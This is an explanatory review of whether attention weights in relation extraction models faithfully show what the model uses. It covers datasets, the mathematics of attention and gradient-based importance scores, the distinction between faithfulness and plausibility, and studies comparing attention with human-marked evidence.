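# Attention weights as explanations in relation extraction, and whether they show what a model uses

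## Relation extraction, attention weights and what counts as an explanation

Relation extraction is the task of identifying from text which relation, if any, holds between two named entities, such as people, places or companies. From the sentence "Victor Hugo is born in Besançon", a relation extraction system should output the fact (Victor Hugo, born in, Besançon). Such facts fill knowledge bases, the databases that search engines and question-answering programs use. Many extraction systems are neural networks that contain attention weights, numbers that set how strongly the network draws on each word or sentence. Developers often show these weights to users as the reason for an output, for instance by shading the words with the largest weights. Researchers disagree about whether the shaded words are the ones the output depended on.

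### One sentence, a bag of sentences, a document

Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of relation extraction task since the emergence of Transformers*, describe the output of relation extraction as (subject, relation, object) triples. They distinguish closed extraction, where the relations come from a fixed list, from open extraction, where the system uses a verb phrase from the text as the relation. The standard datasets described here all use closed extraction, so the system picks a relation from the list or answers that none holds.

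In the simplest setting, the system receives one sentence with two marked entities and returns a label. *Re-TACRED* (2021) gives the example "John Doe lives in Miami", where the subject is a person and the object a city. The format comes from TACRED, a dataset of about 106,000 sentences. Crowd workers labelled each sentence with one of 41 relations or with "no relation", which covers 79.5% of the examples. For *TACRED Revisited* (2020), Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig asked trained annotators to recheck the development and test examples that at least half of 49 models had got wrong, and the annotators changed about half of the labels. One faulty label gave Havana as Alan Gross's city of residence, based on a sentence about his arrest at the airport there.

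CoNLL04, from Roth and Yih's *A Linear Programming Formulation for Global Inference in Natural Language Tasks* (2004), is a smaller sentence-level dataset of 1,437 news sentences. Its five relations are "located in", "work for", "organisation based in", "live in" and "kill". Each takes a different pair of entity types. For example, "kill" needs two people, "live in" a person and a place, and "work for" a person and an organisation. Once a system knows the types of the two entities, at most one relation is possible, so it only has to decide whether that relation holds and can do well without using the verb.

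Labelling sentences by hand is expensive. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) avoided most of the cost by taking the labels from Freebase, a large public database of facts. In this method, called distant supervision, if Freebase lists Edwin Hubble's place of birth as Marshfield, every sentence that mentions both Hubble and Marshfield becomes a training example for "place of birth". Mintz and colleagues also pooled the sentences for each entity pair, because one sentence may not be enough to identify the relation. "Steven Spielberg's film Saving Private Ryan" could mean that Spielberg directed, wrote or produced it, and a sentence with "directed by Steven Spielberg" may not say that the thing he directed is a film. Together, the two sentences support the relation between a film and its director.

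All the sentences that mention a given pair of entities form a bag, and the label applies to the bag as a whole. Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, checked samples for three relations and found that when Freebase lists a relation between two entities, a sentence mentioning both fails to express that relation about 31% of the time in the New York Times and 13% of the time in Wikipedia. In one of their examples, Roger McNamee is the founder of the investment firm Elevation Partners. A sentence with "founded by Roger McNamee" expresses the relation, while one that introduces him as a managing director of the firm does not, although both are in the same bag. Riedel and colleagues therefore assumed only that at least one sentence in the bag might express the relation, so the system has to determine which one.

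Their dataset, FB-NYT, aligns Freebase facts with New York Times articles and became the standard one for this setting. It circulates in several versions. *Distantly Supervised Relation Extraction with Sentence Reconstruction and Knowledge Base Priors* (2021) reports that in one of them about 27.5% of the test instances involve entity pairs that also occur in the training data, so scores from different versions are hard to compare. The version that Shahbazi, Fern and colleagues (2020) used in *Relation Extraction with Explanation* has 52 relations and 472,963 training sentences in about 253,000 bags. The bags average fewer than two sentences each, so many must contain just one. Only 1,950 of the roughly 97,000 test bags have any relation.

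In the last setting, the system must find every relation in a whole document. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *DocRED*, built the usual dataset from 5,053 Wikipedia introductions and 96 relations. By their count, at least 40.7% of the facts can be inferred only from more than one sentence. In an article on a Swedish orchestra, for example, one sentence places the building Riddarhuset in Stockholm and another identifies Stockholm as the capital of Sweden. A reader needs both to conclude that Riddarhuset is in Sweden. The annotators marked the supporting sentences for each fact, so DocRED can be used to test explanations as well as outputs. However, they missed many facts. According to *Relation as a Prior* (2025), the relabelled edition, RE-DocRED, has 28.1 facts per training document, compared with 12.5 in the original.

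### How attention works

To predict a relation, a network with attention combines several items, such as the words of a sentence or the sentences of a bag, into one vector (a list of numbers). It does this in four steps.

1. An encoder, the part of the network that turns text into vectors, produces a vector $h_i$ for each item $i$.
2. The network scores each vector against a query $q$, another vector, which in many of these models is a fixed set of numbers learned in training. The score $s(h_i, q)$ may be a simple product of the two vectors or the output of a small network of its own.
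3. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1.
4. The network multiplies each item's vector by its weight and adds up the results.

In symbols, the attention weight $\alpha_i$ and the combined vector $c$ are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(s(h_i, q))}{\sum_j \exp(s(h_j, q))}, \qquad c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i .$$

A final layer converts $c$ into a logit (a raw score, not yet a probability) for each relation.

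Suppose the bag for McNamee and Elevation Partners has three sentences: the "founded by" sentence with a score of 2, the "managing director" sentence with a score of 1, and a sentence that merely mentions both names, with a score of 0. Softmax gives them weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights can't simply be read as shares of the credit, because each one depends on the scores of the other sentences in the bag as well as its own. If the "founded by" sentence is removed, the weight on the "managing director" sentence rises to 0.73, though that sentence hasn't changed. A sentence alone in its bag gets a weight of 1 even if it is irrelevant. Softmax weights are also never negative, so they cannot mark an item as evidence against the output. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines this limitation.

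Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, repeat this operation many times. Each word (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word) has its own query, which the network scores against the tokens in the text. The network then mixes the vectors of the others into a new vector for the word. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned way of forming queries and scores, and passes the new vectors to the next layer. The base version of BERT, a transformer that many relation extraction systems use as their encoder, has 12 layers of 12 heads. A sentence of 30 tokens therefore produces 144 tables of 900 weights, or 129,600 numbers. Anyone who wants to show a user one weight per word has to choose among them or average them.

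### Other ways to score importance

A model computes attention weights as part of making a prediction. Other scores take some extra computation and measure how an output logit responds to each input item. Shahbazi and colleagues define three such scores for sentences in a bag, and the same definitions apply to words. Here $x_i$ is the vector of item $i$ and $o_k$ is the logit of relation $k$.

Saliency is the size of the gradient, that is, how much the logit would move if the item's vector changed very slightly:

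$$S_i = \left\lVert \frac{\partial o_k}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert .$$

The bars denote the gradient's length, which Shahbazi and colleagues calculate by adding up the absolute values of its entries. Other researchers take the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the vector and sums the products:

$$GI_i = \sum_j x_i[j] \, \frac{\partial o_k}{\partial x_i[j]} .$$

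The result has a sign, so it can count an item against a relation as well as for it.

Leave-one-out is the most direct of these measures. It removes the item, runs the model again and records the change in the logit:

$$LOO_i = o_k - o_{k,-i} ,$$

where $o_{k,-i}$ is the logit without item $i$.

A toy model shows how far the scores can differ. Let each item be a single number, $a = 0.1$ and $b = 3$, and let the logit be $2a - b$. Saliency is 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, which makes $a$ the more important item. Gradient times input is 0.2 for $a$ and −3 for $b$, which makes $b$ far more important and means that it counts against the relation. Because the model is linear, leave-one-out gives the same values as gradient times input if removing an item means setting it to zero. To mark this difference, Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, call the size of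 the gradient "sensitivity" and keep "saliency" for measures like gradient times input. Much of the literature uses "saliency" for the gradient's size, as in the definition above.

Real networks are not linear, and all of these scores can miss evidence that a nonlinear model uses. If two sentences in a bag both express a relation, and either is enough to push the logit to its ceiling, then removing one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The gradient is also zero at the ceiling, so the other two scores are zero as well, even though the model would have no evidence for the relation if both sentences were removed.

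To compare two sets of scores, researchers often turn each into a ranking and compute Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of items and check whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order. With $C$ pairs in the same order, $D$ pairs in opposite orders, and $n$ items without ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2} .$$

Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings, through 0 for unrelated ones, to −1 for reversed ones. If attention ranks four sentences A, B, C, D and a human annotator ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The formula uses only the order, so the top sentence counts the same whether its weight is 0.98 or 0.30.

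### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether a high tau between attention and a human annotator makes attention a good explanation depends on what the explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that earlier work had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model".

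An explanation can convince readers without being correct about the model, and vice versa. Imagine a model that outputs "live in" whenever a sentence contains a person and a place, whatever the verb. It gives the right answer for "John Doe lives in Miami", and an explanation that highlights "lives" would satisfy almost any reader. That explanation would be wrong, because the model would give the same output for "John Doe flew over Miami". An explanation that highlights only the two names would be correct about the model, but most readers would consider the names a poor reason for the answer. Alt and colleagues found a similar pattern in real relation extraction models, which exploited clues in the entity names and could often classify a relation correctly with little access to the rest of the sentence.

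Jacovi and Goldberg give a more extreme case, a fictional system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would do better at their task because they would learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, but the highlighting would still misdescribe what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor human performance can establish faithfulness. They also rule out comparison with the correct answers, because an explanation of a wrong output should be as accurate as an explanation of a right one. On this view, agreement between a model's attention and a person's rationale (the words or sentences the person marks as evidence) measures plausibility. Testing faithfulness means changing the model or its input and observing the output, and researchers have long disagreed about which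 changes are fair.

They do not expect any method to pass such tests perfectly. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and a critic can always find an input where the omission matters. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That standard seems sensible for attention too, since a single counterexample is little evidence of how often attention would mislead a user.

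In their definition of faithfulness, "reasoning" means the computation that produced the output, whether or not it resembles anything a person would do. Relation extraction researchers use the word in other ways. Yao and colleagues report that 61.1% of the relation instances they sampled from DocRED require reasoning, by which they mean the inferences a reader would have to make, such as the step from Stockholm to Sweden. A model could output Riddarhuset's country without that step if its training data had already linked Riddarhuset to Sweden.

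It also differs from reasons that a model writes down. The prompts in *Revisiting Relation Extraction in the era of Large Language Models* (2023) ask for the relations in a CoNLL04 sentence with "a reasonable explanation". In one worked example, the relation is that Bruno Pusterla works for the Italian Agricultural Confederation, and the explanation is that he is a top official there. A person would cite this as evidence for the fact, but a language model could write the same sentence after choosing "work for" simply because one entity was a person and the other an organisation.

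## Why attention became the usual explanation in relation extraction

The earliest relation extraction systems needed no separate explanation because people wrote their rules by hand. Ringwald and colleagues trace the field back to Fastus, a system from 1992. For example, a rule might output "born in" whenever the words "was born in" stand between a person's name and a place name. A user can find out why such a system produced a fact by looking up the rule that matched. This explanation is faithful because the system only matches rules. An expert who finds a bad rule can also rewrite it without affecting the others.

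Hand-written rules miss most facts, though. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2017), in *Position-aware Attention and Supervised Data Improve Slot Filling*, tested a system of 4,528 word patterns and 169 grammatical patterns on TACRED. Of the relations it extracted, 85.3% were correct (its precision), but it found only 23.4% of the relations in the data (its recall). The neural network they built had a precision of 67.7% and a recall of 63.2%. Its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 65.4, compared with 36.8 for the patterns.

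*It Takes Two Flints to Make a Fire* (Tang and Surdeanu, 2022) describes the same shift across the field, in which neural networks gradually replaced rules because they classified better, but people could no longer read a system's reasons off its rules. An attention layer seemed to restore some of that ability, since it produced one number for each word or sentence. Researchers mostly added it to raise accuracy, and the explanations were a by-product.

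### Attention over words

The words that determine the relation can appear anywhere in a sentence. Earlier systems located them with parsers and dictionaries such as WordNet, which introduced errors. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2016), in *Attention-Based Bidirectional Long Short-Term Memory Networks for Relation Classification*, wanted a network that could find them from the raw text. Their encoder, a bidirectional LSTM, reads the sentence once in each direction, updating a running memory at every word, and produces a hidden state $h_i$ for each word $i$. The attention layer scores each word as $w \cdot \tanh(h_i)$, where $w$ is a learned query shared by all sentences and tanh squeezes each entry of the hidden state between −1 and 1. As usual, softmax then turns the scores into weights, which are used to sum the hidden states.

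Zhou and colleagues wrote that the network can "automatically focus on the words that have decisive effect on classification". Their evidence was its F1 score on SemEval-2010 Task 8, a dataset of 10,717 sentences with nine relations such as cause-effect. The network scored 84.0 with attention, and a comparable network without it scored 82.7. With smaller word vectors, the scores were 82.5 and 80.7. Zhou and colleagues did not print any attention weights. A gain of one or two points suggests that the weighted sum is useful, but it doesn't show which words had large weights or whether those words were decisive.

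Zhang and colleagues worked with longer sentences, which average 36.2 words in TACRED and 19.1 in the SemEval data. They saw two weaknesses in earlier networks. An LSTM decides how much of each word to keep before it has read the whole sentence, and most networks either ignored the positions of the two entities or used them only locally. Their attention score therefore has four ingredients:

$$u_i = v \cdot \tanh(W_h h_i + W_q q + W_s p_i^s + W_o p_i^o) .$$

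The query $q$ is the LSTM's last hidden state, which summarises the sentence. The vectors $p_i^s$ and $p_i^o$ encode how far word $i$ is from the subject and the object. In "Mike and Lisa got married", the word "married" is four places from "Mike" and two from "Lisa". The matrices $W$ and the vector $v$ are learned, and softmax turns the scores $u_i$ into weights.

In this design, Zhang and colleagues explicitly interpreted each weight as the word's relative contribution to the vector that represents the sentence. This is a narrower claim than saying that the weight measures the word's contribution to the output, because the layers after attention may make little use of some parts of the vector. Zhang and colleagues also shaded three sentences according to the weights. "Graduated from", "niece" and "chairman" stood out, and each is a good clue to the relation in its sentence. However, the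 network also put weight on the irrelevant phrase "refused to name the three". It tended to put a lot of weight on the object entity too. Zhang and colleagues had replaced the entities' names with their types, such as "person" or "organisation", and they attributed the weight on the object to how much its type reveals about the relation.

Removing the attention mechanism lowered F1 on the development data from 66.2 to 64.7, so the network kept most of its performance without attention. The three shaded sentences are useful illustrations, but they can't establish how often the weights highlight a good clue.

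### Attention over the sentences of a bag

The problem with distant supervision is that some sentences mention both entities without expressing the relation. One early neural method kept only the most promising sentence in each bag. Yang, Ng and colleagues point out in *Multi-level Attention-Based Neural Networks for Distant Supervised Relation Extraction* that this throws away the information in all the others. A plain average keeps that information but gives irrelevant sentences as much influence as relevant ones. Selective attention, introduced in 2016, computes an average with learned weights, so irrelevant sentences can have less influence.

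Shahbazi and colleagues used a version of it in which each relation has its own query $q$, its own scoring vector $r$ and its own constant $b$. An encoder turns each sentence $n$ into a vector $x_n$. The attention weights are

$$a_n = \frac{\exp(x_n A q)}{\sum_m \exp(x_m A q)} ,$$

where $A$ is a learned diagonal matrix, which rescales each entry of $x_n$ before the comparison with $q$. The network adds up the sentence vectors with these weights, multiplies the sum by $r$ and adds $b$. Because the multiplication by $r$ can be done sentence by sentence, the logit is

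$$o = \Big(\sum_n a_n x_n\Big) \cdot r + b = \sum_n a_n s_n + b , \qquad s_n = x_n \cdot r .$$

The number $s_n$ is the score of a single sentence. If the bag held only that sentence, its weight would be 1 and the logit would be $s_n + b$. With several sentences, the logit is a weighted average of their scores, plus the constant $b$. The sigmoid function then converts the logit into a probability.

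For example, a bag for the pair Marie Curie and Warsaw might contain three sentences. The first two say that she was born there, and the third says that she visited. The relation is "born in", with $b = 0$, and the numbers are invented.

| Sentence | Weight $a_n$ | Score $s_n$ | Product $a_n s_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Warsaw is the birthplace of Marie Curie. | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |
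| Marie Curie visited Warsaw in 1932. | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |

The logit is 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.7, which gives a probability of about 0.85. The visit sentence has a positive weight but a negative score, so it lowers the logit. A user who sees only the weights would probably take it for weak support. The two birth sentences have the same score but different weights. This is possible because the weights depend on $q$ and the scores on $r$, and nothing in the formula makes the two vectors agree.

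The encoder processes each sentence separately, so the vector for the first sentence contains nothing from the other two. Its weight of 0.5 therefore refers only to that sentence's text, although softmax makes the size of the weight depend on the other sentences' scores. A word-level weight can't be tied to a single word as clearly, because the hidden state at one word can carry information from its neighbours.

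The logit splits into one product per sentence only if nothing nonlinear comes after the weighted sum. Some of the networks that Shahbazi and colleagues tested combine the bag's vector with vectors for the two entities and pass the result through another nonlinear layer, so a sentence has no fixed score $s_n$. Another of their networks, DirectSup, gets its weights from a classifier trained on extra labelled sentences. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, but the weights need not sum to 1. For each entry of the bag's vector, DirectSup takes the largest weighted value instead of the sum, so a sentence with a high weight can supply few of the entries.

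The weights are also specific to one relation. *Cross-relation Cross-bag Attention for Distantly-supervised Relation Extraction* (2018) gives the example of two sentences about Jimi Hendrix and London. One reports that he died there in 1970, and the other mentions that he and the composer Handel lived at adjacent addresses there. The second sentence is good evidence for "lived in" but poor evidence for "died in". A separate query for each relation lets the network weight the sentence differently for each, so an explanation has to specify which relation it concerns. The 2018 paper treats this separation as a flaw, because recognising the second sentence as good evidence for "lived in" should help the network give it less weight for "died in".

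Yang and colleagues combined the two kinds of attention, first over the words of each sentence and then over the sentences of the bag. Of the 100 facts that their network ranked highest, 84% matched Freebase, compared with 76% for the same network with sentence attention only. They presented three bags of two sentences each as a case study. For Robert L. Johnson as founder of Black Entertainment Television, a sentence with "who founded" had a higher weight than one about his selling the company. The ranking was equally sensible for Muhammad Yunus and Grameen Bank. In the third bag, both sentences contained "Cork, Ireland" and supported the fact that Ireland contains Cork, and they had equal weights.

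These examples make the case for attention look stronger than it is. If a bag has one good and one bad sentence, random weights would rank them correctly half the time, so a few correct rankings would be easy to find in a large test set.

### Attention in documents and transformers

An entity in a document may appear in several sentences and take part in several relations. If the network uses one vector for the entity, that vector mixes the context for all those relations. ATLOP, a document-level system from 2021, addresses this with localized context pooling, which reuses attention weights that the transformer has already computed. For each entity pair, and in each attention head, it multiplies the subject's attention weight on each token by the object's weight on the same token. It then adds the products across heads and rescales the totals to sum to 1. ATLOP uses these totals to weight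 the tokens in a context vector specific to that pair.

Suppose that in a single head, three tokens have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the subject and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 from the object. Multiplying each token's two weights gives 0.06, 0.09 and 0.06, or about 0.29, 0.43 and 0.29 after rescaling. The middle token scores highest because its weights from both entities are moderate. The technique reduces the transformer's many tables to one number per token for each pair of entities, which is easy to display as shading.

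Whether a transformer's attention weights contain information about relations is a separate question. Chizhikova, Murzakhmetov and colleagues (2022) tested this with BERT in *Attention Understands Semantic Relations*. From each sentence they took the two entities and the word that names the relation, such as "Moscow", "Russia" and "capital". Each of BERT's 144 heads gives a weight to each of the six directed pairs among these three words, which makes 864 numbers. A simple classifier that received only these numbers identified the relation, out of 95, with an F1 of 0.863. With a randomly initialised BERT, F1 was 0.018, so the information must come from what BERT had learned in training.

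On raw text, where the system had to find the three items itself, the best F1 was only 0.176. The number of possible combinations grows with sentence length, from an average of 20 in sentences of under ten tokens to more than 61,000 in those of 100 to 150. On a sample of DocRED, the system scored 0.208, while REBEL, a transformer trained to write out the facts as text, scored 0.503.

The result only weakly supports using attention as an explanation. In the successful test, Chizhikova and colleagues supplied the word that names the relation, so the weights were not needed to find it. The classifier also combined hundreds of weights, whereas a person would look at one shaded sentence. Even if a classifier can recover the relation from the weights, an extractor built on BERT may rely on other information in BERT's vectors.

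### Reasons for using the weights as explanations

Attention suits distant supervision particularly well because selecting evidence is part of the task. A one-sentence bag offers no choice, but bags with a relation tend to be larger. The test set that Shahbazi and colleagues used has 6,444 sentences in its 1,950 bags with a relation, an average of 3.3 per bag. However, the network is trained only to predict the correct label. If the entities' names give the relation away, it can predict that label with most of its attention weight on the wrong sentence. The argument is weaker for attention over words, because the label applies to the whole sentence and Zhang and colleagues found that a network can do nearly as well without selecting words this way.

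The weights also require no extra computation, since the network has to compute them anyway. Leave-one-out on a 30-word sentence takes 30 more runs of the network, but gradients need only one additional backward pass, the same computation that training performs for every example. In the bag model, leaving out whole sentences also takes little computation, because the encoder handles each sentence separately. The sentence vectors can be stored, so removing a sentence only means recomputing the softmax and the sum. Saving computation is therefore a good reason to prefer attention to leave-one-out for words, but a poor one for sentences.

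Attention is also an appealing explanation because a few trigger words often express a relation. Tang and Surdeanu give the example "John's daughter, Emma, likes swimming", where "daughter" is enough to identify the relation between parent and child. In "John was born in France", the important words are "born" and "in". For such sentences, shading two or three words makes a short and convincing explanation, and softmax can produce this pattern by concentrating most of the weight on a few words.

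But the trigger is only one of the clues. *Semantic Relation Classification via Bidirectional LSTM Networks with Entity-aware Attention* (2019) points out that a reader who sees only the words "crash" and "attack" would be more likely to guess cause and effect than part and whole. For this reason, its network uses the entity pair to compute attention. Shahbazi and colleagues argue that entity names can be so informative that a network may not need the rest of the sentence. The large weights that Zhang and colleagues' network puts on object entities fit this argument. An explanation that highlights only the trigger may therefore leave out part of what the network used.

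The low recall of the hand-written patterns also suggests that the phrases expressing relations are far more varied than examples like "born in" imply. If a short list of phrases expressed most relations, thousands of patterns should have found more than 23.4% of them. The figure doesn't measure how many relations lack a trigger, because some of the missed relations may have triggers that nobody thought to write down.

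Finally, human rationales are scarce, and Shahbazi and colleagues call them expensive to acquire. Attention doesn't need them, because the network learns its attention weights from the labels. But the shortage also made the weights hard to check. Shahbazi and colleagues had to annotate the New York Times test sentences themselves before they could evaluate explanations on them.

The shortage has eased. DocRED includes supporting sentences, and Tang and Surdeanu needed an average of only seven hand-written rules per relation on TACRED, and four on CoNLL04, to train a component that marks important words. Developers who want explanations can now train models to produce them, for example with evidence-supervised attention.

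### LISA, an alternative from 2018

Even when attention weights were most popular, neural extractors could be explained without them. In *LISA*, Gupta and Schütze (2018) explained a recurrent network by giving it progressively longer beginnings of a sentence and recording the probability of the relation each time. For "demolition was the cause of terror", the probability of cause-effect was 0.35 up to "the" and 0.39 up to "cause". It rose to 0.77 with "of" and 0.98 with the marker that opens the second entity. Their explanation consisted of the words around the point where the probability first reached 0.5, here "cause of". The same procedure produced "born in" for a birthplace and "married" for a spouse.

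LISA measures the output directly, so its numbers are more clearly connected to the prediction than attention weights are. But it needs one run for each word, and the credit a word gets depends on the order of reading. In the example, "cause" adds only 0.04 and "of" adds 0.38, though most readers would consider "cause" more important. The 0.38 can't be credited to "of" alone, because the network receives each word together with its neighbours. Gupta and Schütze also tried several thresholds between 0.4 and 0.7 and, after inspecting the patterns, chose 0.5 because it gave the most salient and interpretable ones. That choice favours plausibility, so the neat patterns are weaker evidence of what the network relied on.

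### How common attention explanations are

Attention is a common component of relation extraction models. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Relation Extraction*, list 17 leading models on three datasets. By their classification, five use attention as a distinct part of the encoder, two use neither attention nor a pretrained language model, and the other ten build on pretrained language models, most of which are transformers and so also contain attention.

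It is harder to establish how often developers offered the weights as explanations. Shahbazi and colleagues cite eight studies of attention-based extractors and conclude that work on the problem had focused on accuracy and that little was known about whether the models were right for the right reasons. Zhao and colleagues still list explainable relation extraction among directions for future research. In their overview of explanation methods, Tang and Surdeanu treat attention as one option alongside gradients, changes to the input and simpler models that imitate the network. The baselines they name for their own experiments include saliency and several methods that change the input, but not attention.

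Attention was therefore the usual explanation only in the sense that it came built into the extractor and researchers could use it to illustrate their papers with a few shaded words or ranked sentences. Zhou and colleagues included no such illustrations, and the examples from Zhang and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues total three sentences and three bags.

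## Whether attention picks the evidence that people pick

To measure how often attention highlights good evidence, researchers need many examples in which people have marked the evidence, and a score for how closely the attention weights match those marks. So far attention has done better at ranking whole sentences than at finding single words, although the scores for these two tasks are not directly comparable.

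### Sentences in a bag

Shahbazi and colleagues took the 1,950 FB-NYT test bags that have a relation and recorded whether each sentence supports the relation on its bag's label. The bag for Namibia and Windhoek, for example, has the relation "capital". A sentence about a man's bail conditions supports it because it calls Windhoek the capital of Namibia, but a sentence about the billboard he put up in Windhoek does not.

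They then took all 1,097 pairs of sentences where both come from the same bag but only one supports the relation, and computed Kendall's $\tau$ between the annotation and each importance score. Without ties, a score ranks the supporting sentence higher in a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of these pairs. Random scores would get half of them right.

Shahbazi and colleagues first looked at cases where the selective attention network was confident and correct (it gave the true relation a probability of at least 0.76). The attention weights put about 85% of the pairs in the right order, for a tau of 0.69. Gradient times input, saliency and leave-one-out each ordered roughly 60% of the pairs correctly, with taus of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.16.

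When the network gave the true relation a probability of 0.25 or less, tau for attention fell to 0.21, and the other three scores were close to zero. Part of this drop follows from the network's design, because a network that puts most of its weight on irrelevant sentences will tend to miss the relation. The drop is not evidence against attention as an explanation of these outputs, because if the network failed by weighting the wrong sentences, a faithful explanation should highlight those sentences.

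The good result also held for only one of the two networks that Shahbazi and colleagues tested. In the other, DirectSup, tau for attention was only 0.26 on confident correct predictions, slightly below the 0.29 for gradient times input. DirectSup's weights come from a classifier that estimates whether a sentence expresses any relation at all, so a sentence that expresses a different relation can get a high weight. DirectSup was still slightly more accurate at extracting relations than the other network.

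The 1,097 pairs can come from at most 1,097 bags, so at least 853 of the 1,950 bags contributed nothing to these figures. Those bags had only one sentence, or all their sentences supported the relation, or none did. *How Knowledge Graph and Attention Help?* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of such bags from the New York Times data. Two sentences that both report the killing of Amadou Diallo by New York police had weights of 0.73 and 0.27, though both are good evidence for their bag's relation. In a bag labelled "capital" for Israel and Jerusalem, neither sentence expresses the relation, but softmax still gave one of them a weight of 0.65, so a user would probably take it for the evidence.

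Shahbazi and colleagues had not released their annotations by 2021, so Hu and colleagues built a dataset in which the right answer is known in advance. They started from sentences that each express one of 80 relations. They made another good sentence for an entity pair by inserting the pair into a sentence that expresses the same relation, and an irrelevant one by inserting it into a sentence that expresses a different relation. Each of the 8,000 test bags has one good and one irrelevant sentence.

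After training on bags with one good and one irrelevant sentence each, a BERT-based network with selective attention gave the good sentence the larger weight in 88% of test bags with the same makeup, which corresponds to a tau of 0.76. The share fell to 75% when half of the training bags had only good or only irrelevant sentences, and to 71% when all of them did. Real training data contain many such bags, and a network can't learn to choose between good and irrelevant sentences from a bag that has only one kind.

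### Words in a sentence

Tang and Surdeanu included attention in their experiments because it remains a popular explanation. They trained SpanBERT, a variant of BERT, to classify relations after replacing the entity names with their types. BERT models add a special token to the start of each sentence to collect information for the classifier. Tang and Surdeanu used the last layer's attention weights from this token to the words.

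They compared attention with saliency and several other methods:

- LIME and SHAP hide random sets of words and fit a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output.
- CXPlain estimates how much the output changes when each word is hidden.
- Greedy adding starts from an empty sentence and repeatedly adds the word that most increases the probability of the relation.
- The unsupervised rationale method trains a component to select words, guided only by the relation labels.

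Tang and Surdeanu marked the human rationales themselves, for 100 sentences from TACRED and 60 from CoNLL04. They worked independently and did not see what any method had highlighted. They looked for the smallest set of words whose replacement would change the relation, as replacing "born in" with "moved to" would. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of about 0.70. Sometimes a sentence has two sufficient reasons, as when someone is "the CEO and president" of a company. They compared each method with both annotators and reported the higher score.

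They also ran a larger automatic test on sentences that match one of their hand-written rules, counting the words in the rule as the evidence. The table gives the F1 scores from both tests.

| Method | TACRED, human | CoNLL04, human | TACRED, rules | CoNLL04, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 26.5 | 38.9 | 30.3 | 69.4 |
| Saliency | 23.4 | 24.4 | 30.2 | 42.4 |
| LIME | 18.1 | 30.1 | 32.5 | 68.5 |
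| SHAP | 16.8 | 23.3 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| CXPlain | 36.5 | 27.8 | 53.6 | 50.0 |
| Greedy adding | 30.2 | 32.2 | 40.8 | 29.6 |
| Unsupervised rationale | 8.3 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| All words between the entities | not tested | not tested | 78.2 | 77.3 |
| Tang and Surdeanu's extractor | 62.1 | 59.0 | 95.8 | 99.5 |

Their own extractor scores highest in every column, but they had trained it partly on rules of the same kind. Among the methods that explain a network after training, attention matched the human rationales best on CoNLL04. Each method could mark only one word per sentence on that dataset, and the word marked by attention was in the rationale about 61% of the time. With 60 sentences, the sampling error on that figure is about 12 percentage points either way, so attention's lead over greedy adding may not be real. On TACRED, where the methods could mark three words, about 41% of the words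 marked by attention were in the rationale. CXPlain and greedy adding both did better.

Simply marking every word between the two entities needs no model, yet it matched the rules better than attention did. On TACRED, this method scored 78.2 against the rules, while attention scored 30.3. The test favours this method because many of the rules match short phrases between the entities. Attention did much better on CoNLL04, but even there, marking the words between the entities found more of the rule's words.

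Smirnova, Yang and Cudre-Mauroux (2024), in *XCrowd*, collected human evidence on a larger scale. Crowd workers first judged whether a relation held and then highlighted the words they had based their judgment on. Three people worked on each of 5,586 tasks from a corrected edition of TACRED and 376 from CoNLL04. On a sample of 85 tasks, their combined highlights agreed well with an expert's, with F1 scores of 0.85 for TACRED and 0.92 for CoNLL04.

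Smirnova and colleagues compared these highlights with LIME, SHAP and the words between the entities. They did not score attention weights, although one of their three extractors was the position-aware attention network that Zhang and colleagues built for TACRED. On TACRED sentences that this network classified correctly, LIME matched the highlights with an F1 of 0.92. For SpanBERT, LIME scored 0.73 and the words between the entities scored 0.75.

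Tang and Surdeanu had measured an F1 of 18.1 out of 100 for LIME on SpanBERT and TACRED. Much of the difference between this score and the figures from Smirnova and colleagues probably comes from the scoring. For each sentence, Smirnova and colleagues chose the cut-off between important and unimportant words that best matched the human highlights. Their figures are therefore an upper limit, since a user who wants an explanation has no human highlights for setting the cut-off. Tang and Surdeanu used a fixed number of words and tested only sentences that no rule matched, which are probably harder. Scores for agreement with human evidence therefore mean little outside the study they come from.

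When an extractor was wrong, agreement fell sharply. For SpanBERT on TACRED, the F1 of LIME was 0.73 on correct predictions and 0.44 on wrong ones. Almost all of the fall was in precision, so LIME highlighted more irrelevant words but missed few relevant ones. Precision also fell, from 0.66 to 0.47, for the method that highlights the words between the entities and ignores what the network computes. The fall in agreement is therefore not enough to show that bad evidence caused the errors. Sentences with a lot of irrelevant text between the entities are harder to classify, and the right words in them are harder for any method to find. The same could be true of some of the bags in which Shahbazi and colleagues saw low agreement.

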